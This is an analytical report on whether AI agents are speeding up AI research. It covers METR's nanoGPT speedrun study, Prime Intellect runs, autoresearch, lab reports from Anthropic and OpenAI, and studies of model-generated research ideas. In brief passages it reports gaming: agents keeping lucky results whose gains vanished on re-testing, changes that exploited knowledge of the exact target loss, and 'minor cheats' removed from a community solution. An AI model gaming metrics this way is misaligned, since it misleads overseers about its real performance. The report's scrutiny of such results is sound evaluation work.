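To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These records took about 142 hours and gave a total improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The estimates for the six known records were too low on average, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500. The human curve is therefore a straight line, $h(x) = x/2500$, where $x$ is in dollars and $h(x)$ is the improvement in per cent.

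This figure is probably too low. One contributor estimated that he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That adds about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, which is more than the average of 24 hours reported in the interviews for the six records. The figure also leaves out the work behind published papers that contestants borrowed from. According to the language model's estimates, a borrowed idea took about 2 hours per 1% gain, and an original one took about eight times as long.

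The effort needed for a 1% gain hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR relates this to a standard model of research, $\dot A / A = R A^{-\beta}$, in which $R$ is research effort and $A$ is the speed already achieved. The exponent $\beta$ equals $1/r$ in Forethought's model. If the effort per 1% stays constant while $A$ doubles, $\beta$ is near zero and $r$ is far above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range. The estimates of effort are too crude to support a strong conclusion, since the language model's figures agreed only weakly with what the contributors remembered.

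For the agents' curve, METR started six models from record 78 and gave each up to $10,000, five days and 32 GPUs. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1%. At the estimated human rate, a 4% improvement costs $10,000.

METR reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains that two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had seemed to make during their runs vanished. These models had kept the luckiest of many equally good versions, the same error that inflated the results of earlier automated searches. If all of the about 650 versions GPT-5.5 produced had a true loss exactly at the target, testing each one once at the 1% level would still pass six or seven by chance. The four other models kept part of their gains after the reruns, and their horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300.

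The contest's maintainer then told METR that he would accept about 70% of the two best models' ideas into the shared code. The accepted ideas account for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. His favourite was a faster data loader, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of training. Opus 4.8's largest gain came from giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps. The maintainer rejected two changes that depended on knowing the exact target loss, including one that froze part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target.

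He described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Of the ten main changes by the two models, only two changed the architecture, and both adjusted the width of an attention window. Human records in the contest more often include new parts. The study is therefore better evidence of how well agents tune existing designs than of how well they invent architectures, even though the rules left them free to invent.

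The horizon itself is sensitive to the assumed human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the estimated human time changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest estimate the two models swap ranks. The absolute figures are therefore less reliable than the re-tested improvement at a fixed budget, which does not depend on guesses about how long people took.

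Another weakness is that METR's agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and used them wastefully. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. One human contributor spent about $3,000 on GPUs for all 18 of his records, and one of the two contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR expects a more economical setup to lower the cost without raising the maximum gain by much. The study also measures agents working alone, and people with AI help may do better than agents or people alone.

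METR discarded earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record because the agents applied improvements they remembered from later records. No model showed knowledge of records after record 78. The models' developers have not disclosed whether they train on the speedrun. If they do, the agents would look better here than on an unfamiliar problem.

### Why agents win at small budgets and lose at large ones

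Even if an agent outperforms a person on a $1,000 budget, ten such runs don't outperform a person with $10,000. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. The agent picks the low apples cheaply but can't reach the higher ones. Once the low apples are gone, more runs find nothing new, while a person keeps finding apples higher up.

According to this model, earlier human work shouldn't make an agent look worse relative to people, because people find easy and hard improvements alike. Earlier work by agents should make it look worse, because it uses up improvements that the next agent could have found. Record 78 already contained some agents' work, including record 72, which came from an AI system. As agents contribute more records, each new AI model will start with fewer improvements within its reach, and its horizon may shrink even if it is better. A fair comparison would require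 starting every AI model from the same old record, but newer ones may have read the later records.

The older models' curves flattened almost immediately. The curves for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept rising as budgets reached thousands of dollars, by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. People still overtake these agents, because doubling a person's budget doubles their improvement. METR expects that the agents' curve will eventually stop falling behind, and the horizon will then be undefined. If that happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

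METR's July results may already understate what agents can do. In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that trains models, published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which tested newer agents on a different track of the speedrun. That track fixes the architecture and the data, and entrants change the optimiser, the starting values and the settings to try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. It can't produce a new architecture, but it tests many of the same research skills.

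Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models, without internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The latest human claim was 2,600 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human claim. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 only 8%, so METR's best models were far behind the best of a few months later. Chance also affected the results. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising of at least three runs.

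None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, but the better models tested them more carefully. They repeated experiments with doubtful results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. In more than 40 runs, the agent discovered on its own that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPUs are not fully deterministic. Weaker models dropped whole groups of ideas after one unlucky result. One of them, Grok 4.5, twice rejected a useful normalisation because of bugs in its own code.

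The improvement on this track seems to come from reliability and hardly at all from originality. An earlier experiment supports this. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents with internet access made about 10,000 training runs on the same track and lowered the record from the human 2,990 steps to 2,930. But they relied heavily on optimisers that people had just published. At one point people beat the agents' record, and the agents retook it by adopting the newer human ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

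### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a minimal version of the same kind of experiment. An agent edits one file of training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes on one GPU and measures its error on unseen text. If the error has gone down, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old version, and in either case it then tries something else. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

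The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. Every run lasts five minutes, so a design that takes longer per step gets fewer steps, and the agent can't win just by making the network larger. However, the time limit favours designs that learn quickly on one particular chip. Scores from different chips are not comparable, because a faster chip fits more training into the same five minutes.

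*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that in an early demonstration, agents made 110 changes to nanochat's code in 12 hours and improved its loss without slowing training. A five-minute run can't show whether such changes transfer to a larger model. The nanochat *Leaderboard* uses a harder test: the training time needed to beat the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 across 22 evaluations. METR lists speed-ups in nanochat among autoresearch's results. Around then, the training time needed to match GPT-2 also fell from three hours to two within a month, but people were improving the same code, partly with ideas from the speedrun, so the gain can't all be credited to the agents.

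AIRA-Design, one of Meta's two systems, later reached 0.968 bits per byte on the same problem. In a public project called autoresearch@home, dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on it together. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) compares that community's best solution with one from Recursive's own automated research system. Recursive removed some minor cheats from the community's solution and averaged its score over ten seeds on a newer chip, Nvidia's B200. The community's solution scored 0.9372, and Recursive's scored 0.9109. The community's solution also needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match Karpathy's original overnight result.

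A 1.3-fold saving would equal about four months of progress at Gundlach and colleagues' rate, if it transferred. It is more relevant to architecture than most contest results because one of the biggest gains came from a new layer that gives the network a richer memory of the last few tokens. But the changes also covered the optimiser, the training objective and the compiler, so the new layer accounts for only part of the saving.

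Even starting from a plain transformer with an ordinary optimiser, Recursive's system lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. This is less impressive because the underlying models may have known many of the public techniques, as Recursive admits. On the nanoGPT speedrun, where the community had already used most of those techniques, the system lowered the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8%. At METR's rate, the same improvement would cost about $6,900 in human labour.

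### Discovery rates in the public record

If agents were making many discoveries, the total number of discoveries should rise even if nobody credits the agents. In August 2026, METR therefore looked for changes of slope in records of discovery, with January 2026 as the likely turning point.

Discoveries of security flaws in software have risen sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Microsoft's yearly rate of disclosed flaws is about 2.5 times that of 2025. The rise is smaller for severe flaws and much smaller for flaws that attackers are known to have used. METR thinks discoveries in mathematics have probably increased too, though this is harder to measure. They include three AI-assisted solutions in 2026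 to problems from well-known lists.

It found no comparable change in seven series that track the efficiency of algorithms:

| Series | Recent history | Known AI contributions |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Little progress from January to August 2025, regular progress since | Five |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Latest acknowledged record cut the time by about 23% | The latest acknowledged record |
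| Hutter Prize, compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None claimed |
| Gurobi, commercial optimisation software | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in four yearly releases | None credited |
| MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems | Largest waves of better solutions in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One patch that made it 0.6% faster |
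| Matrix multiplication, theoretical limit on the number of operations | Exponent fell from 2.3737 to 2.3713 after 2010 | None |

The five contributions to nanoGPT account for a fairly small share of its overall progress. The series is hard to interpret because some contestants may have used AI without mentioning it. METR thinks this undisclosed use could conceivably have caused the faster progress since late 2025. Agents gathered and analysed the data for the whole review, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

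The flat series surprised METR because a research team had reported in January that a simple system advanced the state of the art on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. METR offers four possible explanations for the difference between fields: spending, difficulty, secrecy and data quality.

Spending could explain a lot. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing security flaws. METR values all the human work on the nanoGPT speedrun over two years at about $250,000, so even a small fraction of Anthropic's budget would greatly increase spending on the contest. Difficulty could also matter, because language models may be better at some kinds of discovery than others. Under the apple-picking model, one possible reason is that every unexamined program has its own easily found bugs, while all contestants in a speedrun search the same few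 hundred lines of code.

Secrecy is especially plausible for AI research, because a company has little reason to publish a method that makes its training cheaper. Contestants may also be working with weaker research agents than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, including pretraining code. A flat public record is therefore only weak evidence that discovery inside companies is not speeding up. The last explanation, poor data, applies less to the speedruns than to most other fields, because every record has a date, a time and code that others can run.

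### What change of slope would be a sign

The human pace in the nanoGPT speedrun gives a definite threshold. Between February 2025 and March 2026, the record fell from 179.8 to 85.56 seconds, an average of a little over 5% a month. The decline then slowed to about 3% a month through June, even with Recursive's result included. If the earlier pace resumed, the record would reach about 56 seconds by December 2026, or about 40 seconds at twice that pace on a logarithmic scale.

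A threshold of this kind has to cover at least six months, because progress has always been uneven. The record hardly fell for eight months in 2025, and then at one point fell by 20% in three months, or about 7% a month. Those three months alone would have looked like a dramatic acceleration. Six months at twice the average pace, or over 10% a month, would far exceed anything since the early catch-up phase, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques.

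The comparison would also have to account for spending on agents. A faster pace on a constant budget would be much stronger evidence than a faster pace from running many more agents. METR's curves offer a way to check this. In July, the best agents achieved less than a 1% improvement for $10,000. An agent that achieved 4% for the same amount, after re-testing and the maintainer's review, would match people at that budget.

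To show that agents are discovering better architectures, the extra records would have to come from new layers or connections. Records could also come faster because agents adjusted schedules and data loaders, without discovering any better designs. The new layers or connections would then need to be tested in a larger model, as Jordan did at 1.5 billion parameters. A faster pace in the CIFAR-10 speedrun during the same months would strengthen the evidence, because a single gifted newcomer could speed up progress in the nanoGPT speedrun with or without agents. Ten of its 38 contributors account for 90% of its progress.

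## What AI laboratories report, and which designs reach released models

The companies that train the largest models have the best data on whether agents are improving them, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published much of it. Their reports cover AI's share of research work, speed-ups on test tasks, efficiency gains in production, and how quickly models are improving overall.

A high figure for one of these does not imply a high figure for the next. Agents can do much of the work without speeding it up if people spend the time saved supervising the agents. Agents can make a test program many times faster because nobody has optimised it before, and speeding up production code saves little if that code takes up little of a training run. Even a real saving in production leaves the overall pace unchanged if people were already finding savings of that size just as often.

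### AI's share of the work

In September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

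To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's own model, Claude, then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Agents had already changed the company's work by then, so the list may include tasks that staff would not have taken on without Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one such case, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors in April 2026. An engineer estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Such tasks raise AI's share of the work without replacing anything researchers used to do.

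Even at face value, a 26% share implies only a modest speed-up. If those tasks had taken up 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the staff would finish the same work in 74% of the time, a 1.35-fold speed-up. Supervising Claude would reduce this figure, and Claude's help with the other tasks would increase it. The index does not measure time, so it can't show which effect is larger.

Supervision appears to take up a lot of time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's interactive agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Under these conditions, running more agents would add less to research than one would expect from the extra agent-hours.

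The amount of code exaggerates progress even more. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day that spring as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude's share was above 90% by September, citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing. According to the filing, the average engineer's daily code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

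OpenAI uses a different milestone, an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced person a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached this milestone by its own measurements. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Such a system could code and test a new layer, but a person would normally have to decide that the layer was worth testing.

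OpenAI also reports that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), judged its results on real research tasks flat. Success rates are hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. As they come to trust the agents, they may hand over harder problems, which would hide an improvement. They may also learn which requests work, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI's chart groups tasks by the time a person would need, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The chart also leaves out tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automatic classifier could not determine.

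### Speed-ups on test tasks

Anthropic runs the same test each time it releases a model. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version must still give correct results. It rewrites the code, runs and times it, and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

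Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In the nanoGPT speedrun, where experts had already optimised the code, the best agent in METR's July study gained only about 1.5%. The models and tasks differ, but the starting code probably explains most of the gap.

The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, since they all start from the same code. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in 11 months is a large gain in one research skill. The comparison with people is less informative because it covers only a few hours of human work. Anthropic gives no figure for what an expert could reach in a week or a month.

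A good result on a test task may also fail to transfer. In another experiment, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97% using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production. An architecture that does well in a small experiment may likewise not transfer to larger models.

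### Efficiency gains in production

Companies have also reported gains in the systems they run. The clearest example comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the versions that score best. According to the company's May 2025 announcement, quoted in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This made one kernel (a small program that runs on the chip) 23% faster and reduced the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%.

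To see how 23% became 1%, let $p$ be the share of training time that the kernel used to take and $s$ its speed-up. The new training time, as a fraction of the old, is

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = 1 - p + \frac{p}{s}$$

With $s = 1.23$ and a total of 0.99, $p$, the kernel's share of training time, is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that much. If AlphaEvolve made every other part of training 23% faster too, training as a whole would be only 23% faster. Larger savings would require repeated improvements to the same code or a design that needs fewer operations.

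A 1% reduction in training time is a compute multiplier of 1.01. It would shorten a three-month training run by about a day, and if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it equals about three days of progress. But Google measured the reduction in the training of a full-size model, so it doesn't have the main weakness of the results from controlled experiments.

OpenAI reports a larger gain in running models. GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large model can check them all at once instead of producing them one by one. The resulting improvements raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%, which reduces the compute per token by about 13%. OpenAI does not make clear how much of the method came from the AI and how much from its staff.

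Neither gain comes from a new architecture. AlphaEvolve's kernel computes the same matrix products as before, and a speculator works alongside the large model without changing its layers. Both gains still matter for the feedback loop, because in Forethought's model, generating text 15% more efficiently would let a lab run 15% more automated researchers on the same chips. But they are evidence that agents do well at making existing calculations more efficient, where a short test clearly shows whether a change worked. Finding a better way for a network to store and use information is a different task, and these gains don't show that agents can do it.

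### The overall pace

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Three months later, METR published a higher estimate after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own work on research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

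The two statements can be reconciled if AI accounts for only part of the doubling. For example, if AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace 1.6-fold, which is below Anthropic's twofold mark. But if AI caused nearly all of it, METR's estimate is clearly higher than Anthropic's. METR also doubts whether Anthropic was cautious enough in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

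Staff opinion had been a poor basis for such judgements. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in productivity, which Anthropic expected to be too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May 2026 and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample and its coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument.

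METR's new estimate is better evidence because it draws on how the models perform. Its main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's running version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. The commentary concedes that, based on released models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. The speed-up is much clearer when the company's unreleased models are included. The estimates have also been rising. The commentary cites a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold from the system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, about 1.7-fold from the card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9-fold after the newest internal models are added. These estimates share most of their data, so they don't independently confirm the speed-up.

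The public frontier, the best score of any company's released models, shows no such doubling. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, its slope since September 2024 is about 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year in October 2025, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 178. The acceleration may be real but visible only in unreleased models, or Anthropic may have sped up while the industry as a whole did not. A company that starts behind a rival can also improve faster for a while by catching up.

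The ECI is a lagging indicator and is too coarse to detect a single good design. With Cunningham and colleagues' values, a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency adds about 1.7 points, or a month and a half of progress at the recent rate, and a 10-fold gain would add 15 points, or about a year's worth. A lasting rise above the trend line in several companies' released models would show that overall progress had sped up, but not why. If training compute kept growing at its old rate and the index rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, the extra 14 points would correspond to a further 8.6-fold yearly gain in efficiency, but that gain could come from data or training methods as easily as from architecture.

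Research inputs have grown much faster than the pace of progress. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. If the pace of progress only doubled, the return on the extra inputs looks low, which would suggest a small $r$ in Forethought's model. But this comparison makes the return look lower than it is, because much of the growth is too recent to have affected a finished model, and because staff and experimental compute grew far less than 250-fold.

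Progress could also speed up without any new architecture. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents that do this routine work reliably could double the pace of progress without changing the architecture. METR's estimate is therefore strong evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, but much weaker evidence that agents are discovering better architectures.

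### Adoption as a test

A more direct test is whether a company uses an agent's design in a released model. In Burtsev's terms, adoption is part of $\chi$, the share of a research gain that reaches later models. Adoption is also hard to fake, because a company that trains a large model with a bad layer wastes a lot of money.

Human designs show how long this can take.

| Design | Published | Released model that uses it | Interval |
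|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, a state-space layer | December 2023 | Jamba, from AI21 (March 2024) | 4 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba (September 2025) | 9 months |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | October 2025 | Kimi Linear, from Moonshot (October 2025) | None |

All three models also keep some full-attention layers. Moonshot invented KDA and published the paper and the model together, so the last interval doesn't show how long the company had worked on the layer. When a company adopts an outside idea, the delay includes testing it, writing fast code for it and waiting for the next large training run. The first model a company releases with a new design is often an experiment. Alibaba's decision to keep Gated DeltaNet for its Qwen3.5 models in 2026 is better evidence than its first use of the layer, because by then the company knew how the layer behaved in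 a large model.

Older automated searches have found small changes that reached released models. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) used an automated search to find Swish, a smooth replacement for the step that sets negative numbers to zero. Swish is now part of the SwiGLU layers in released models such as Meta's Llama. Primer's squared activations are part of Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia released in June 2024. Neither search used language-model agents, and each change was a single simple operation.

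As of early November 2026, no developer of a major language model appears to have announced a released model that uses a layer found by a research agent. ASI-Arch's designs had been public for about 16 months, longer than any interval in the table. The apparent lack of adoption counts somewhat against them, though their slow training and small measured gains would be enough to explain it. CFDN appeared only in October 2026. If it followed the same schedule as Gated DeltaNet, the first model to use it would arrive around July 2027, so its absence so far is almost no evidence either way.

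For illustration, a forecaster might start with a 20% probability that agents are rapidly discovering better architectures. She might also estimate a 30% chance that, by late 2026, a major model will include a layer publicly identified as discovered by an agent if the claim is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. Finding such a layer would raise her probability for the claim to 60%. Finding none would lower it only to about 16%, because adoption takes time and companies may not say where a layer came from.

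A company may adopt an AI-designed layer because it makes long texts cheaper to process, even if the layer makes the model slightly less capable. Adoption would be the strongest evidence of a better design if the developer published a comparison with a human-designed layer at matched compute, used the new layer throughout its main model, and kept it in the next one.

### What secrecy hides and what outsiders can infer

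A company can withhold much of the evidence behind an independent review from its readers. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative for their conclusions about risk, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

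Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, one of which he summarised as AI not yet being able to make the most important contributions to model training by itself. A new architecture with a large multiplier would presumably be such a contribution, but Anthropic would also want to redact that discovery if agents had made it.

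Outsiders can learn the most from open weights, the published parameters of a model. The weights come with code that runs them, so anyone can see which layers the model uses and how many. Other researchers can then train small models with and without a new layer, using the same compute, and measure the gain. The weights do not show who invented the layer, how many designs failed before it, or what the search cost.

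For a closed model, speed gives some clues. The time a model takes to read a prompt of $n$ tokens is roughly

$$T(n) = an + bn^2$$

where the second term comes from full attention. Suppose a model takes 10 seconds to read a very long prompt. If a prompt twice as long takes close to 40 seconds, full attention dominates the work. If it takes about 20 seconds, the model probably uses linear or windowed attention in most layers. A similar test works for the model's answers, because each new token takes longer as the text grows with full attention but not with linear attention. A better speculator would speed up answers to short prompts too, so comparing short and long texts helps to separate the two kinds of gain.

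These measurements can mislead because a provider may store the results of earlier prompts, move long requests to more chips, or serve fewer customers at a time. An outsider would have to repeat the test with fresh prompts at different times of day. Even then, the test could show that a company had switched to some form of attention that needs less compute, but not that it had found a better one than its rivals.

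Prices are weaker evidence. A 13% saving per token, like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol's speculator, could lead to a price cut, a higher profit or no visible change. A price cut could also come from newer chips, a smaller model or competition. Falling prices across the industry show that a given level of capability is getting cheaper, but not whether architecture is the cause. An unusually large price cut for long texts only, together with reading times that grew in proportion to length, would be better evidence of a new attention design. An evaluator would still need the company's research records to find out whether an agent had designed it.

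## Tests of original research ideas from language models

A company's research records could show that an agent was the first to write down a design, but not that the idea was original. The agent might have found it in a paper or taken a step any specialist would have taken. For a forecaster, an idea is original if it is new, is not obvious from the existing literature, and works when tested.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had only found solutions in already published papers, so this well-known claim failed the first condition. Swapping one standard normalisation for another in a small model may be new, but it fails the second condition because every specialist would think of it. Most ideas that meet the first two conditions fail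 the third.

Early studies mostly measured novelty, because an expert can rate the novelty of a written idea in half an hour, while finding out whether the idea works may take months.

### Ratings before and after the work

In the largest early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each for better ways to prompt language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide their source. On a ten-point scale, 79 expert reviewers rated the machine ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations.

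The comparison favored the language model because most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in only the top 43% of their past ideas. The ratings were also unreliable. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarter of ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an unusual idea could score well even if it wasn't feasible.

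In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, chosen at random within their preferred topics. People came up with 19 of the ideas, and a language model generated the other 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
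|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects the difference is not statistically significant. The machine ideas therefore lost their advantage, but the study does not establish whether they were worse.

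Part of the fall may be due to chance in the first round of reviews. The 24 machine ideas had an average expected effectiveness score of 6.00 before they were carried out, compared with 5.48 for all the machine ideas in the first study, while the 19 human ideas started slightly below their own group's average. If these differences came from lenient and harsh reviewers, they would have disappeared in a second round of reviews regardless of the experimental results. Measured from the full groups' averages, the machine ideas lost about 1.0 points relative to the human ones instead of 1.8, which is still a large drop.

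The novelty score also fell by a point, even though testing an idea can't change whether somebody had it before. Presumably the reviewers could see more clearly from a finished paper how similar the method was to earlier ones. High novelty ratings for untested ideas are therefore almost no evidence of rapid discovery, because we would expect them whether or not the ideas were good.

### Ideas tested by experiment

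Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had no chance to learn from results. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let newer models do so in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Their system turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the score. In each round of the search, a model writes variants of ideas that have beaten the baseline, along with entirely new ideas. It writes more variants and fewer new ideas as the search goes on.

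The researchers tried this search on two tasks. The first was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for teaching mathematics to a small model. The search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. The best recipe removed two parts of GRPO and used carefully tuned settings. On the second task, a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was by then below 2.1 minutes.

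On the speedrun task, GPT-5's changes to settings had an average loss of 3.25, about the same as the baseline. Its ideas that needed new code did far worse on average, at 3.89, but the best of them reached 3.17 and beat every change to settings. A lab that judged its agents by their average result would reward tuning and discourage the unusual ideas that produce the best results.

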